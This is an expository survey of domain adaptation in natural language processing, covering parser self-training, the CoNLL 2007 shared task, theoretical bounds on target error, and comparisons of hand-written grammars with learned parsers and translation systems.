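Self-training uses unlabelled text more directly. A developer runs a parser on the text, adds its analyses to the training data as if annotators had made them, and retrains the parser. This might reinforce the parser's mistakes, and most early trials failed.

McClosky and colleagues succeeded with a parser that had a second stage, called a reranker. The parser proposes its 50 most probable analyses of a sentence. The reranker then puts them in a new order, using more than a million detailed features that the parser mostly could not use while building the analyses. In self-training, the parser can therefore learn from better analyses than the ones it would have chosen. They tested this on the Brown Corpus:

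| System | F1 on Brown |
|---|---|
| Parser trained on the WSJ | 82.9 |
| The same, with a reranker | 85.2 |
| The same, after self-training on 2.5 million newspaper sentences | 87.8 |
| Parser and reranker trained on Brown | 88.4 |

Without any labelled Brown text, the system scored within 0.6 points of one trained on it. It is doubtful whether this counts as domain adaptation, because the unlabelled sentences came from the *Los Angeles Times* and the Brown test text was mainly fiction. When McClosky and colleagues instead added the parser's analyses of Brown text, the score of the parser and reranker together fell from 86.6 to 86.1 on a separate set of Brown sentences. They could not explain the drop.

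Self-training on news improved the parser in general. Foster, Wagner and colleagues (2007) report in *Adapting WSJ-Trained Parsers to the British National Corpus Using In-Domain Self-Training* that it raised F1 on the WSJ by 0.8 points. The gain on Brown was 2.6 points, so self-training also narrowed the difference in F1 between the two corpora. One likely reason is that the millions of extra sentences supply examples of ordinary English missing from the parser's original training data, which helps more with fiction than with the financial news it was already trained on.

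McClosky and Charniak (2008), in *Self-Training for Biomedical Parsing*, conceded that the earlier experiment had made the parser more flexible without adapting it to a particular domain. They ran a harder test on biomedical abstracts, in which about 25 percent of the words were missing from the WSJ training text, compared with about 6 percent in Brown. On development sentences, the parser and reranker scored 80.4 without self-training and 81.4 after self-training on news. After self-training on 270,000 sentences from biomedical abstracts instead, they scored 84.3 on the final test sentences, against 80.2 for the best earlier parser. The earlier parser had no reranker, but adding the reranker without self-training had brought the score only to 80.4, so most of the improvement must have come from adapting the parser to the domain with unlabelled abstracts.

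They also tried biology textbooks, hoping that books written for beginners would bridge news and research. The textbooks gave a score of 82.8 and the abstracts 83.4, with 37,000 sentences of each.

Foster, Wagner and colleagues had similar success with the British National Corpus. Self-training on a million of its sentences raised F1 from 83.9 to 85.6 on that corpus and from 91.3 to 91.7 on the WSJ. They may have succeeded where McClosky and colleagues had not because they had much more text than the Brown training set could supply. They also included ten copies of the WSJ treebank in training so that the parser's own output would not outweigh it.

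### The 2007 shared task

Each of these trials compared a new method with its inventors' own baseline, but a 2007 competition tested different groups' methods on the same data. According to *The CoNLL 2007 Shared Task on Dependency Parsing* (Nivre, Hall and colleagues, 2007), the groups received about 450,000 annotated words from the WSJ, large amounts of unannotated text from the target domains, and 200 annotated sentences from biomedical abstracts for use during development. The final test was on chemistry abstracts, with an optional second test on conversations between parents and children, and the groups had no annotated text from either domain.

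Sagae and Tsujii (2007) described the winning system in *Dependency Parsing and Domain Adaptation with LR Models and Parser Ensembles*. They trained two different parsers on the WSJ, one of which processed sentences from right to left, and ran both on the unlabelled target text. They added a sentence to the training data when both parsers gave it the same analysis. On the biomedical development text, each parser's labelled attachment score was 78 to 79 overall, but above 90 on the sentences where the two agreed. Retraining on about 200,000 words of these sentences raised the score to 82.1, although three parsers combined by voting scored 81.9 without using any target text.

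In the final test, Sagae and Tsujii scored 81.1 on the chemistry abstracts, compared with 89.0 for their entry on the WSJ. Dredze, Blitzer and colleagues came third with 80.2, using a parser with no adaptation. The difference between the two chemistry scores amounts to 42 words out of 5,001, or two words if the type of each link is ignored. In *Frustratingly Hard Domain Adaptation for Dependency Parsing* (2007), Dredze and colleagues concluded that no group had significantly improved on a good unadapted parser.

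One group used structural correspondence learning and ranked seventh of the eight groups that trained only on the supplied data. This ranking provides little evidence about the method, because the group's parser was also among the weakest on Wall Street Journal text.

Dredze and colleagues had tried hard to adapt theirs. Among other things, they tried instance weighting, which changes how much each training example counts:

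total loss = Σ wᵢ × loss(sentence i)

Training a parser means minimizing its total loss, a measure of how badly it does on the training sentences, and ordinarily every sentence has equal weight. Dredze and colleagues gave more weight to WSJ sentences that resembled biomedical text, judged by their length, their number of verbs or a classifier trained to tell the two domains apart by their tag sequences. None of these weightings helped, and every reduction in the amount of training text made the parser worse. Weighting individual words by their frequency in the target text brought tiny gains that were not statistically significant.

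They also removed features that seemed unlikely to transfer, added groups of words with similar behaviour, and used other parsers' output. Some of these changes helped a simpler parser or one with less training text, but none improved their best parser.

### Different rules for noun phrases

To find out why, Dredze and colleagues examined the parser's errors on the biomedical development text. The parser had linked 90 percent of words to the right head on Wall Street Journal text and 84 percent on the biomedical abstracts. Accuracy fell by 2 percentage points for verbs, 3 for adjectives, 9 for nouns and 23 for numbers. Nouns contributed more to the overall drop than numbers did, because they made up a third of the words and numbers less than 4 percent.

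The two sets of annotators treated noun phrases differently. To save work, the WSJ annotators gave most of them no internal structure, so in "the New York State Insurance Department" every word depends directly on "Department". The biomedical annotators marked the structure inside the phrase. In "the detoxication enzyme glutathione transferase P1-1", they made "enzyme" the head of the whole phrase, with a chain of links among the last three words. The parser attached every word to "P1-1", as the WSJ rules require, and this counted as a series of errors.

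The annotators also tagged names differently. The WSJ annotators labelled the names of companies and people as proper nouns, which make up nearly 10 percent of the words. The biomedical annotators labelled the names of genes and proteins as common nouns, so the proper noun tag rarely appeared and the parser could seldom use what it had learned from it.

This would explain why so many methods failed. Unlabelled abstracts contain no information about the annotators' rules. Instance weighting only changes how much each WSJ sentence counts, and no WSJ sentence has the biomedical structure. In terms of the error bound that theorists were developing, both the text and the correct answers had changed.

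As a check, Dredze and colleagues gave a simpler parser the correct links between nouns, and its accuracy on the abstracts rose from 78 to 87 percent. They concluded that most of the loss came from those links. This result shows that nouns were the main difficulty, but not that differences in annotation were the reason. Strings of unfamiliar nouns are hard to analyse under any rules, and the correct links would have improved the parser's score on the WSJ too, though they do not report by how much. Accuracy fell by 4 points for links between two familiar words, by 15 if one word was unknown, and by 26 if both were. Dredze and colleagues attribute this to the same annotation problem, because most of the unknown words were nouns, but new vocabulary could cause errors even if the annotation rules were identical.

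The best system linked only 62.5 percent of words to the right head in the conversations between parents and children, against 83.4 percent in the chemistry abstracts. The conversations should have been easy, since their sentences averaged 13 words and only 6 percent of the words were new, compared with 31 percent in the abstracts. Nivre and colleagues say a major reason for the low score was that the annotators had linked auxiliary verbs, such as "is" in "is eating", to main verbs differently.

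The competition also allowed groups to enter existing parsers, many of which used grammars. The best of these did worse on chemistry than four systems trained only on the supplied data. Nivre (2007), in *Data-Driven Dependency Parsing across Languages and Domains*, thought their main problem was converting their output to the competition's annotation, not the new domain itself.

Differences in annotation guidelines cannot fully explain domain shift. Unlabelled abstracts could not have taught McClosky and Charniak's parser any new guidelines, but they raised its score by about four points. Parsers also lost accuracy in the 2012 competition on web text, even though the same guidelines covered all the text.

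## Theory of learning when the domain changes

Unlabelled text can help a parser with new words but not with new annotation rules, and these are different problems in learning theory. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) defines a domain by how often each input occurs and by a labelling function that gives the right answer for each input, either of which can change without the other.

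Statisticians call the difference between domains covariate shift when only the frequencies of the inputs change. For example, "stock" is a verb in "Stock the pond and net the trout" whether the sentence appears in an anglers' handbook or in the Wall Street Journal, but the Journal has fewer sentences like it. The correct answer can also change while the input stays the same. The annotators of the biomedical abstracts had a special tag for hyphens and the Journal's annotators did not, so the correct tag for a hyphen depends on the corpus.

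The kind of change depends partly on what the system takes as input. If a tagger looks only at the word "stock", the right answer is usually a noun in the Journal and may well be a verb in the handbook. The answer has therefore changed for that tagger, although someone who read the whole sentence would label the word the same way in either source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues allow for this in their theory in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, because a system's features may describe two inputs identically when they need different labels.

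### Importance weighting

Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed the standard remedy for covariate shift in 2000. Each training example x gets a weight, which is its probability in the target domain divided by its probability in the source domain:

weight(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

If the right answers stay the same, the weighted average error on source text equals the ordinary average error on target text, because P_source cancels:

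Σ P_source(x) × weight(x) × error(x) = Σ P_target(x) × error(x)

Suppose that a developer has 1,000 labelled sentences, 900 from financial news and 100 from fishing handbooks, and wants to tag a collection in which the proportions are reversed. The developer has to choose between two taggers with these made-up error rates:

| | News | Handbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training text | 90% | 10% |
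| Share of target text | 10% | 90% |
| Weight | 1/9 | 9 |
| Tagger A's errors | 2% | 30% |
| Tagger B's errors | 6% | 10% |

A looks better without weights, with an average error of 4.8 percent against 6.4 percent for B. Weighting changes the averages to 27.2 percent for A and 9.6 percent for B, which are the error rates to expect on the target collection.

After the correction, 100 sentences carry nine tenths of the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the 1,000 weighted sentences are only about as informative as 123 equally weighted ones. Weighting single sentences is also much harder than weighting whole genres, because most sentences occur only once. A developer can't count how often each appears in the two domains and has to estimate the ratio from features such as words or tags.

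Weighting cannot handle inputs that never occur in the source. If a third of the target collection were text messages and the training text had none, the formula would divide by zero, and there would be no labelled example to weight. Blitzer, Foster and Kakade (2011) treat this as a separate problem. One of their examples is "expression of opioid receptors", a phrase from biomedical abstracts containing words missing from financial news.

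### The adaptation bound

A different approach is to ask how badly a system trained on the source could do on the target. The best-known answer is an upper limit, or bound, on the target error. Ben-David and colleagues published a first version in 2006, and Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, slightly corrected it. It applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a word is a noun:

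target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is the share of source inputs that the trained classifier gets wrong. The other two terms depend on the set of all classifiers the learning program could have chosen, for example every way of setting the weights of a tagger's features.

The divergence is based on how often two classifiers from this set disagree on source text and how often they disagree on target text. It is twice the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. It requires no labels, because it depends on whether the classifiers agree, not whether they are correct.

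The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier can achieve. A tagger that looks only at the word itself has to give hyphens the same tag everywhere, so it will get them wrong in either the Journal or the biomedical abstracts, which adds to λ.

Suppose that a trained classifier gets 4 percent of source inputs wrong and that half the divergence is 10 points. The best joint classifier gets 2 percent wrong on the source and 3 percent on the target, so λ is 5. The bound is then 4 + 10 + 5 = 19 percent, and it follows in three steps:

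1. On the source, the two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 4 + 2 = 6 percent of inputs.
2. On the target, their rate of disagreement can be at most 10 points higher, or 16 percent.
3. The trained classifier can be wrong on a target input only if the joint classifier is wrong there too or the two disagree, which is at most 3 + 16 = 19 percent.

Adding features to a tagger can lower λ, because the tagger could then detect that a text is biomedical and tag its hyphens accordingly. But the added features also enlarge the set of classifiers, which then contains more pairs that disagree at different rates in the two domains, so the divergence stays the same or rises.

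### Telling the domains apart

Nobody can check every pair of classifiers, so researchers estimate the divergence with a shortcut. They label every source text 0 and every target text 1, ignore the original labels, and train a classifier to tell them apart. Its error rate gives the distance:

distance = 2 × (1 − 2 × error)

The distance is 0 if the classifier does no better than a coin toss (an error of 50 percent), 1.6 if its error is 10 percent, and 2 if it never makes a mistake. The shortcut can underestimate the divergence in the bound, because it tests single classifiers instead of pairs and the program may not find the best one. Putting the estimate into the formula therefore doesn't give a guaranteed limit.

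Ben-David and colleagues tried it on a tagger trained on 100 sentences of the Journal and tested on biomedical abstracts. They compared the tagger's 3 million original features with two ways of compressing them into 200 numbers. One mixed the features at random, and the other was structural correspondence learning, which groups words by their behaviour around shared pivot words. The training loss measures how badly the tagger fitted its own training sentences:

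| Features | Training loss | Distance | Tagging error on abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random mixture | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

A classifier trained to tell the two corpora apart had an error of about 5 percent with the original features and about 44 or 45 percent with either compressed version. The random mixture made the corpora hard to distinguish by destroying information that the tagger needed, so a short distance is useful only if the source error also stays low. Unlike the out-of-vocabulary rate, the distance between two corpora also depends on the features used to represent them.

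Product reviews gave a better test of whether distance predicts losses. Blitzer and colleagues trained programs to tell favourable from unfavourable Amazon reviews of four types of product and tested them on reviews of clothing. They used a slightly different distance, from 0 for indistinguishable domains to 1 for perfectly separable ones:

| Source reviews | Distance from clothing | Clothing reviews that make the source useless |
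|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.780 | 2,600 |
| DVDs | 0.715 | 3,100 |
| Electronics | 0.447 | 8,000 |
| Kitchen appliances | 0.336 | 14,200 |

More distant sources led to more errors on clothing, as the theory predicts, but four sources and one target are too few to support much more than a ranking. *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Text Classification via DistanceNet-Bandits* (2020) later tested text classifiers on every pair of domains in its data and found that most of the distance measures it tried correlated with accuracy.

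The last column of the table comes from extending the bound to cases where developers also have some labelled target text. They can train on a weighted mixture of source and target errors, and the theory gives the best weight. The best weight for the source is zero, regardless of how much source text there is, once the number of labelled target examples exceeds roughly 1,600 divided by the square of the distance. The 1,600 reflects the number of features in these tests. The exact figures depend on several simplifications, but in the tests too, training on clothing reviews alone worked best once there were enough of them, however many DVD reviews were available. The theory also fits Daumé's result for biomedical abstracts, where adding Journal text to a labelled target sample made tagging worse.

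A program might lower its target error by learning features that shorten the distance between the domains. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) trains a neural network to learn features that make the domains hard to tell apart, and cites the bound as its foundation. But the bound has a third term, and shortening the distance may raise that term. In the earlier example of book and kitchen reviews, a program could make the two types indistinguishable by treating "leaks" as equivalent to "gripping". It would still judge book reviews correctly, but it would take every complaint about a leak as praise. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, uses a simple constructed case to show that features shared by both domains and a low source error do not guarantee a low target error.

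A shorter distance isn't always necessary either. *Semi-supervised representation learning via dual autoencoders for domain adaptation* (2019) reports good results from new features that shortened the distance on a Reuters news collection and lengthened it on a spam collection.

### Why unlabelled text cannot guarantee success

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no method can, in general, escape the bound by studying unlabelled target text. They considered three assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence, and a single classifier that does well on both domains. The last two are together enough for success, because they make the bound low. Covariate shift combined with only one of them is not enough.

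Their simplest example uses numbers in place of sentences. The source is the odd numbers from 1 to 11, all labelled 0, and the target is the even numbers from 0 to 10, all labelled 1. Each classifier labels numbers below a cut-off 1 and numbers above it 0. Covariate shift holds because no number is in both domains, so none can change its label. The divergence is small because the odd and even numbers alternate, and adding more numbers can make it arbitrarily small. Yet a classifier that labels every odd number correctly will mislabel nearly all the even ones.

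No other method could guarantee a low error rate here. A second case could have the same odd numbers but with every even number labelled 0. A learning program would receive the same labelled odd numbers and unlabelled even numbers in both cases, so any answer it gives for an even number is right in one case and wrong in the other. Its two error rates on the even numbers therefore add up to 100 percent, and at least one is 50 percent or more.

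Text has the same property, since few whole sentences in the biomedical abstracts also occur in the Journal. Unless one also assumes that similar sentences have similar answers, the covariate shift assumption is therefore almost impossible to contradict and guarantees very little.

Ben-David and colleagues also showed that importance weighting can do great good or great harm, with no warning of which. In a version of their example with round numbers, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their labels are 1 up to 0.7, 0 from there to 0.9, and 1 again above 0.9. With the same kind of classifier, ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7 and accepts errors on the top tenth. But all the target inputs lie in that top tenth. Weighting makes the program concentrate on it and move the cut-off to 1. The target errors depend on labels that the program never sees:

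| Target labels | Ordinary training | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| All 1, as in the source | 100% wrong | 0% wrong |
| All 0, the reverse of the source | 0% wrong | 100% wrong |

Weighting assumes covariate shift, which does not hold in the second row. A developer with no target labels cannot detect this.

These results describe the worst case. In practice, structural correspondence learning and self-training improved taggers and parsers on biomedical abstracts without labels from that domain, probably because language is more regular than the worst-case examples. For example, a word that appears where nouns usually appear is usually a noun. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found settings in which unlabelled target data provably helps and can replace much of the labelled source data. But even under very strong assumptions, the total amount of data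 needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

### The term that needs target labels

Differences in annotation rules can raise λ. Dredze and colleagues blamed such differences for most of the loss in the 2007 parsing competition. Making the inputs from the two domains more alike reduces the divergence but not λ, so the bound can stay high even when a method does this well.

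Developers cannot calculate λ in advance either, because measuring it requires labelled target text. Ben-David and colleagues concede that a developer with enough of that text would not need to adapt a source classifier. They left λ out of their calculations for product reviews, reasonably assuming that one classifier could learn the words of praise and complaint for every type of product.

Even with λ set to zero, the bound is usually too loose to predict a loss. For the Journal tagger with its original features, half the estimated distance is 0.9, so the limit on the error would be at least 90 percent, but the tagger got only 25.3 percent of the words wrong. The bound is loose partly because the divergence includes differences that don't affect the task. The word "chapter" helps to separate book reviews from kitchen reviews, but it isn't needed to judge whether a review is favourable.

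The full theorem also has a term for the uncertainty of estimating the divergence from a sample. With 1,600 features and the 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews available for each product type, that term is about 9, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 100 million reviews of each type.

Source text can still be useful when λ is large. Blitzer and colleagues give the extreme case in which every target label is the opposite of the source label. No single classifier does well on both domains, so λ is large, and a classifier trained on the source gets nearly everything in the target wrong. A few labelled target examples would reveal the pattern, and the developer could then reverse the classifier's answers.

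## Hand-written and learned systems tested on the same material

A hand-written grammar is not trained on a source domain, so it might work about equally well on newspapers, laws and novels, or its rules might best fit the texts its writers had in front of them. Running a hand-written system and a learned one on the same unfamiliar text is the most direct way to find out which loses more accuracy. In Vilain and colleagues' tests of name recognition, the best hand-written system lost 33 points of F1 between general news and company filings, and the better learned one lost 32. Tests of parsing and translation gave different results.

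### A Dutch grammar and two learned parsers

Plank and van Noord (2010), in *Grammar-driven versus Data-driven*, compared three parsers of Dutch. Alpino has more than 800 rules and a large dictionary, all written by hand. It predicts the category of an unknown word from its form, such as whether it looks like a name or a compound, and returns a partial analysis if it can't find a full one. MST and Malt learned everything from 7,136 newspaper sentences. The tests covered ten subject areas of the Dutch Wikipedia and thirteen other domains, including medical texts, political speeches and articles on pensions.

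To summarize the results, they averaged each parser's change in labelled attachment score (LAS), giving large domains more weight:

average change = Σ wᵢ × (LAS on domain i − LAS on newspaper text)

Here wᵢ is the domain's share of all the words. Suppose a parser scores 80 on newspapers, 78 on 9,000 words about sport and 84 on 1,000 words about music. The weighted average change is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 4 = −1.4.

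| Parser | LAS on newspapers | Change on Wikipedia | Change on the other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpino | 90.8 | +0.81 | +0.22 |
| Malt | 80.0 | +0.59 | +0.40 |
| MST | 83.6 | −2.2 | −0.27 |

Over all 23 domains, Alpino and Malt were both significantly more robust than MST, but Alpino was not significantly more robust than Malt. Robustness therefore depended on the learning method as well as on whether the system was learned or hand-written. However, Malt scored about ten points lower than Alpino.

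All these changes are small, and some of the variation is lost in the measure because gains in one domain cancel losses in another. Plank and van Noord still preferred it to the standard deviation, which doesn't take into account a parser's score on its source text. By standard deviation, Malt would have been the most sensitive of the three parsers on the thirteen non-Wikipedia domains.

The test may have favoured Alpino, because annotators made the test trees by correcting Alpino's output and may have left some of its doubtful choices alone. Plank and van Noord concede this, but reply that this method kept the annotation rules the same in every domain. Differences in the rules between domains had spoiled the 2007 parsing competition. The test also helped the learned parsers by giving them part-of-speech tags from Alpino, on the new domains as well as the newspapers. In a separate test, these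 tags raised MST's score from 78.7 to 82.1, so some of Malt's robustness may have come from Alpino's grammar.

### Parsing without words

Plank and van Noord then removed every feature that mentioned a particular word from the learned parsers and from the part of Alpino that learns. Measured against the original newspaper scores, the average change on Wikipedia was now −0.63 for Alpino, −4.9 for Malt and −11 for MST. MST appears to collapse, but most of that drop has nothing to do with a new domain. In a longer account, *Dutch Dependency Parser Performance Across Domains*, they also give the newspaper scores without words:

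| Parser | Newspapers, with words | Newspapers, without words | Change on Wikipedia, without words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpino | 90.8 | 89.4 | +0.77 |
| Malt | 80.0 | 73.7 | +1.3 |
| MST | 83.6 | 73.1 | −0.44 |

Without access to the words themselves, MST lost only 0.44 points between newspapers and Wikipedia, compared with 2.2 with them. It was evidently sensitive to the domain mostly because of what it had learned about particular words. That knowledge still added almost nine points on Wikipedia, so discarding it would make the parser more stable but less accurate everywhere. Alpino lost little because it kept its dictionary, which describes how words behave even if they never occurred in the newspaper sentences. Across Wikipedia articles, MST's and Malt's scores tended to fall as the share of unknown words rose (correlations of −0.39 and −0.28), while Alpino's hardly did (−0.07).

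### English outside the Wall Street Journal

The Dutch parsers had little training text and ran with default settings, so stronger learned parsers might have done better. Ivanova, Oepen and colleagues (2013), in *On Different Approaches to Syntactic Analysis Into Bi-Lexical Dependencies*, tested this on English with 33,783 training sentences from the Wall Street Journal (WSJ). They used two of the best learned parsers of the time: the Berkeley parser, which builds phrases, and Bohnet and Nivre's, which links words directly. The third parser used the English Resource Grammar (ERG), the hand-written grammar in Zhang and Wang's tests, and learned to rank its analyses from the same sentences. These are their labelled attachment scores:

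| Test text | Berkeley | Bohnet and Nivre | ERG | Had it served in developing the grammar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ | 86.7 | 86.8 | 91.6 | No |
| Essay on software | 78.1 | 77.7 | 90.0 | Yes |
| Brown Corpus | 79.8 | 78.1 | 89.9 | Hardly |
| Spoken dialogues | 74.4 | 75.3 | 90.2 | Yes |
| Wikipedia | 80.3 | 80.6 | 90.6 | No |

The learned parsers lost up to 12 points outside the WSJ, while the ERG parser lost less than two. Grammar writers can add rules for any text they have studied, which is why the last column matters. The result still holds if the essay and the dialogues are excluded. On Wikipedia, which was new to all three parsers, the ERG parser lost one point and the other two lost six.

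The ERG divides text into words in an unusual way and has about 1,000 word categories, which might have put the learned parsers at a disadvantage. Ivanova and colleagues therefore retested Bohnet and Nivre's parser with ordinary word divisions and tags. Its WSJ score rose to 91.6, against 92.4 for the ERG parser. On other text its score still fell by 6.4 to 8.8 points, while the ERG parser's fell by 0.8 to 2.3. The two parsers were almost equal on familiar text but five to nine points apart on everything else, which is the clearest result of the comparison.

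The grammar's dictionary is probably part of the explanation. It records which prepositions go with each word, as in "look for peace" and "talk about friends". Even on WSJ text, the ERG parser's advantage was greatest on prepositions like these and on conjunctions. A learned parser can acquire the same information only if "look for" occurs often enough in its treebank, which depends on the treebank's domain.

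### The sentences left out

Ivanova and colleagues' treebank omits about 15 percent of the WSJ sentences, either because the ERG parser found no analysis within its time and memory limits or because the annotators rejected every analysis it found. The comparison therefore covers only sentences that the grammar can analyse correctly, and the correct trees are all trees that the grammar produced. The other four test sets come from a treebank built in much the same way.

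The XTAG grammar of the 1990s failed on most short WSJ sentences. Coverage had improved greatly since then, but the 15 percent of sentences missing from the ERG parser's results were still enough to reverse the ranking. If the parser got every word wrong in those sentences, its score on the whole WSJ text would fall below 80.

Ivanova and colleagues reply that a developer can use another parser whenever the grammar fails, and that the combination would "undoubtedly" be more accurate than the learned parsers alone. The arithmetic supports this if the program can tell when the grammar has failed. The combination and the learned parser would then give the same analyses for the 15 percent where the grammar fails, so the combination's overall lead would be 85 percent of the grammar's lead on the rest. On Wikipedia, a lead of seven points would shrink to about six if the grammar failed equally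 often there.

The argument is weaker for sentences for which the annotators rejected every analysis. The parser still returns one of these wrong analyses, so the program has no signal to try another parser. Ivanova and colleagues do not say how the 15 percent divides between the two kinds of failure, so the real lead could be smaller than six points.

### The learned part of a grammar-based parser

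Alpino and the ERG parser are hybrids, in which the rules determine the possible analyses and a statistical model ranks them. For 536 Dutch newspaper sentences, Alpino had 45,011 analyses to choose from after statistical filters had removed many others. Choosing arbitrarily gave an F1 of 76.6, and the ranking model's choices gave 89.4. Always choosing the best analysis would have given 95.7.

The ranking model learns from a treebank, so domain shift should affect it. MacKinlay, Dridan and colleagues (2010), in *Cross-Domain Effects on Parse Selection for Precision Grammars*, measured this by training the ERG's ranking model on either Norwegian hiking brochures in English translation or Wikipedia articles about computational linguistics, then testing each model on both. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of sentences with a completely correct analysis, and the last three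 show F1 on the links between words and on word meanings:

| Test text | Correct, same domain | Correct, other domain | Correct, random choice | F1, same domain | F1, other domain | F1, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking brochures | 52.5 | 36.7 | 13.7 | 90.8 | 84.9 | 77.4 |
| Wikipedia | 44.1 | 33.6 | 13.3 | 87.9 | 82.5 | 77.7 |

Training on the wrong domain lowered the share of completely correct analyses by 10 to 16 points and F1 by 5 to 6 points, about half of what the ranking model gained over a random choice. Because the grammar restricted the possible analyses, a random choice still scored about 77, and only the part of the score above that depended on the training text. This may be why the hybrids were robust, although the rules were not solely responsible for the 77, because the random choices were drawn from the 500 analyses of each sentence that an earlier ranking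 model had rated highest.

These losses are larger than the ERG parser's loss of less than two points in Ivanova and colleagues' tests. However, the two studies used different scores, and the WSJ ranking model was trained on about five times as many sentences. Ivanova and colleagues also changed the test text, while MacKinlay and colleagues kept it the same. If the new texts were easier for the grammar than the WSJ, that would hide part of the loss.

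A small labelled sample helped the ranking model, as it had helped learned parsers. MacKinlay and colleagues estimate that annotating about 750 sentences takes less than 20 hours. Adding roughly that many to the training data from the other domain raised F1 from 84.9 to 88.1 on the brochures and from 82.5 to 84.1 on Wikipedia. Including several copies of the new sentences raised F1 slightly further.

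The hand-written part of the ERG also depended on the domain. Its developers had extended its dictionary specifically for the brochures, and it lacked only 9 percent of their distinct words, compared with 43 percent of those in the Wikipedia articles. Most of the missing words were rare, so they made up only 2.5 percent of all words in the brochures and 7 percent in the articles, counting repeats.

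### German laws and novels

The German parser that Versley compared with a learned one relied on hand-written constraints with weights, such as how bad it is for a verb to lack a subject. It looked for the analysis that broke the fewest and least important of them. Kilian Foth and colleagues had developed it and published most of the scores below, which are F1 on labelled links. The first figure comes from a later version:

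| Test text | Hand-written | Learned from newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 88.1 | 79.7 |
| Online news | 88.1 | 76.9 |
| Light fiction | 91.1 | 78.5 |
| Serious literature | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| Laws | 86.7 | 54.2 |

The mismatch in annotation lowered all the learned parser's scores, so the changes within each column are more informative than the differences between columns. The hand-written parser, whose rules evidently covered the legal constructions, lost only 1.4 points between newspapers and laws, compared with 25.5 for the learned one.

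On serious literature, by contrast, the hand-written parser lost more than the learned one (12.7 points against 8.1). It also scored lower when the type of each link was ignored, 78.0 against 80.7. Versley suspected that the sentences were so complex that the hand-written parser's search often failed to find the best analysis. If so, the search was at fault, and the rules themselves may have been adequate.

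Versley concluded that the two parsers were equally sensitive to the type of text, as long as the text was not too different from the learned parser's training text. The hand-written parser took 68 seconds per sentence, compared with about two for the learned parser. A later version cut this to under ten seconds by starting from a statistical parser's prediction, which made it a hybrid too.

### Rule-based and statistical translation

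In a 2006 translation competition, research groups trained systems on European Parliament debates, then had to translate further debates and a surprise set of newspaper editorials. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) reports an average BLEU score of 26.6 on the debates and 20.4 on the editorials. People's ratings of how much meaning the translations preserved fell from 3.58 to 3.08 out of 5. The only system that did not do considerably worse on the editorials was a commercial product from Systran, which used hand-written rules and had not been adjusted to the debates. This suggests that the editorials were not much harder to translate and that the other systems lost accuracy because of their training text.

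The 2007 competition included a much larger human evaluation, with more than 81,000 judgments. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, report that people ranked Systran's entries first more often than any other group's, 32 percent of the time. Automatic measures ranked them first only 2 percent of the time. The next table compares Systran with the University of Edinburgh's phrase-based system on translation out of English. "Preferred" is the percentage of comparisons with other systems in which people judged the translation of a sentence to be better:

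| Target language and system | Preferred, parliament | Preferred, news | BLEU, parliament | BLEU, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, Systran | 51 | 58 | 12.3 | 14.3 |
| German, Edinburgh | 39 | 46 | 20.1 | 16.6 |
| French, Systran | 35 | 63 | 23.3 | 24.3 |
| French, Edinburgh | 49 | 49 | 26.2 | 23.4 |
| Spanish, Systran | 33 | 48 | 21.2 | 28.1 |
| Spanish, Edinburgh | 47 | 39 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

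For translation from English into French, German and Spanish, people preferred Systran on news in all three languages, although Edinburgh had adapted its system with about a million words of news text. On parliamentary debates, they preferred Edinburgh in French and Spanish. The pattern was less consistent for translation into English. Compared with Edinburgh, Systran did much better on news than on debates when translating from French, but slightly worse from German and Spanish.

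BLEU scores differ from the judges' assessments partly because BLEU gives a good synonym no more credit than a mistake and measures grammar only indirectly. This favours phrase-based systems, which learn the usual wording of their training text, over rule-based ones, which may choose correct words that the reference translator did not use. For translation into English, Callison-Burch and colleagues found that some measures allowing for synonyms or paraphrases matched human judgments better than BLEU did.

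This explanation also fits the change between domains. In German, Systran's BLEU score was 7.8 points below Edinburgh's on parliamentary debates but only 2.3 points below on news. The gap was also smaller on news in French and Spanish. Edinburgh's system had learned the Parliament's habitual phrases, which helped it match the reference translations of the debates. BLEU scores and the judges' ratings differed on which system was better, but in French and Spanish both showed Systran doing better relative to Edinburgh on news than on parliamentary debates.

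The human rankings are not very precise. Two judges comparing the same pair of translations agreed 58 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. The 2007 results are also weaker evidence about hand-written rules than the 2006 results. Systran prepared its 2007 entries with the University of Edinburgh, and their joint paper describes adding statistical post-editing, in which a program learns to correct the rule-based output.

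Canada's National Research Council entered a hybrid of the same kind, combining Systran's rules with its own phrase-based post-editing. In French, people preferred the hybrid's translations in 51 percent of comparisons on parliamentary debates, compared with 35 percent for Systran's own entry. On news, they preferred the hybrid in 49 percent of comparisons and Systran's entry in 63 percent, though they rated the hybrid's fluency and accuracy slightly higher. The hybrid had higher BLEU scores on both kinds of text. Learned corrections clearly helped on parliamentary text, but the evidence for news is mixed.

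### The work behind a grammar

Alpino's developers had worked on it for ten years by the time of the Dutch comparison. They extended its rules and dictionary by running it on large collections of text and looking for words and constructions that made it fail. Its robustness comes partly from this exposure to many kinds of text, whereas MST and Malt were trained on one treebank of newspaper sentences. The comparison shows how well a mature grammar can perform, but not whether writing rules is a better use of time than annotating sentences.

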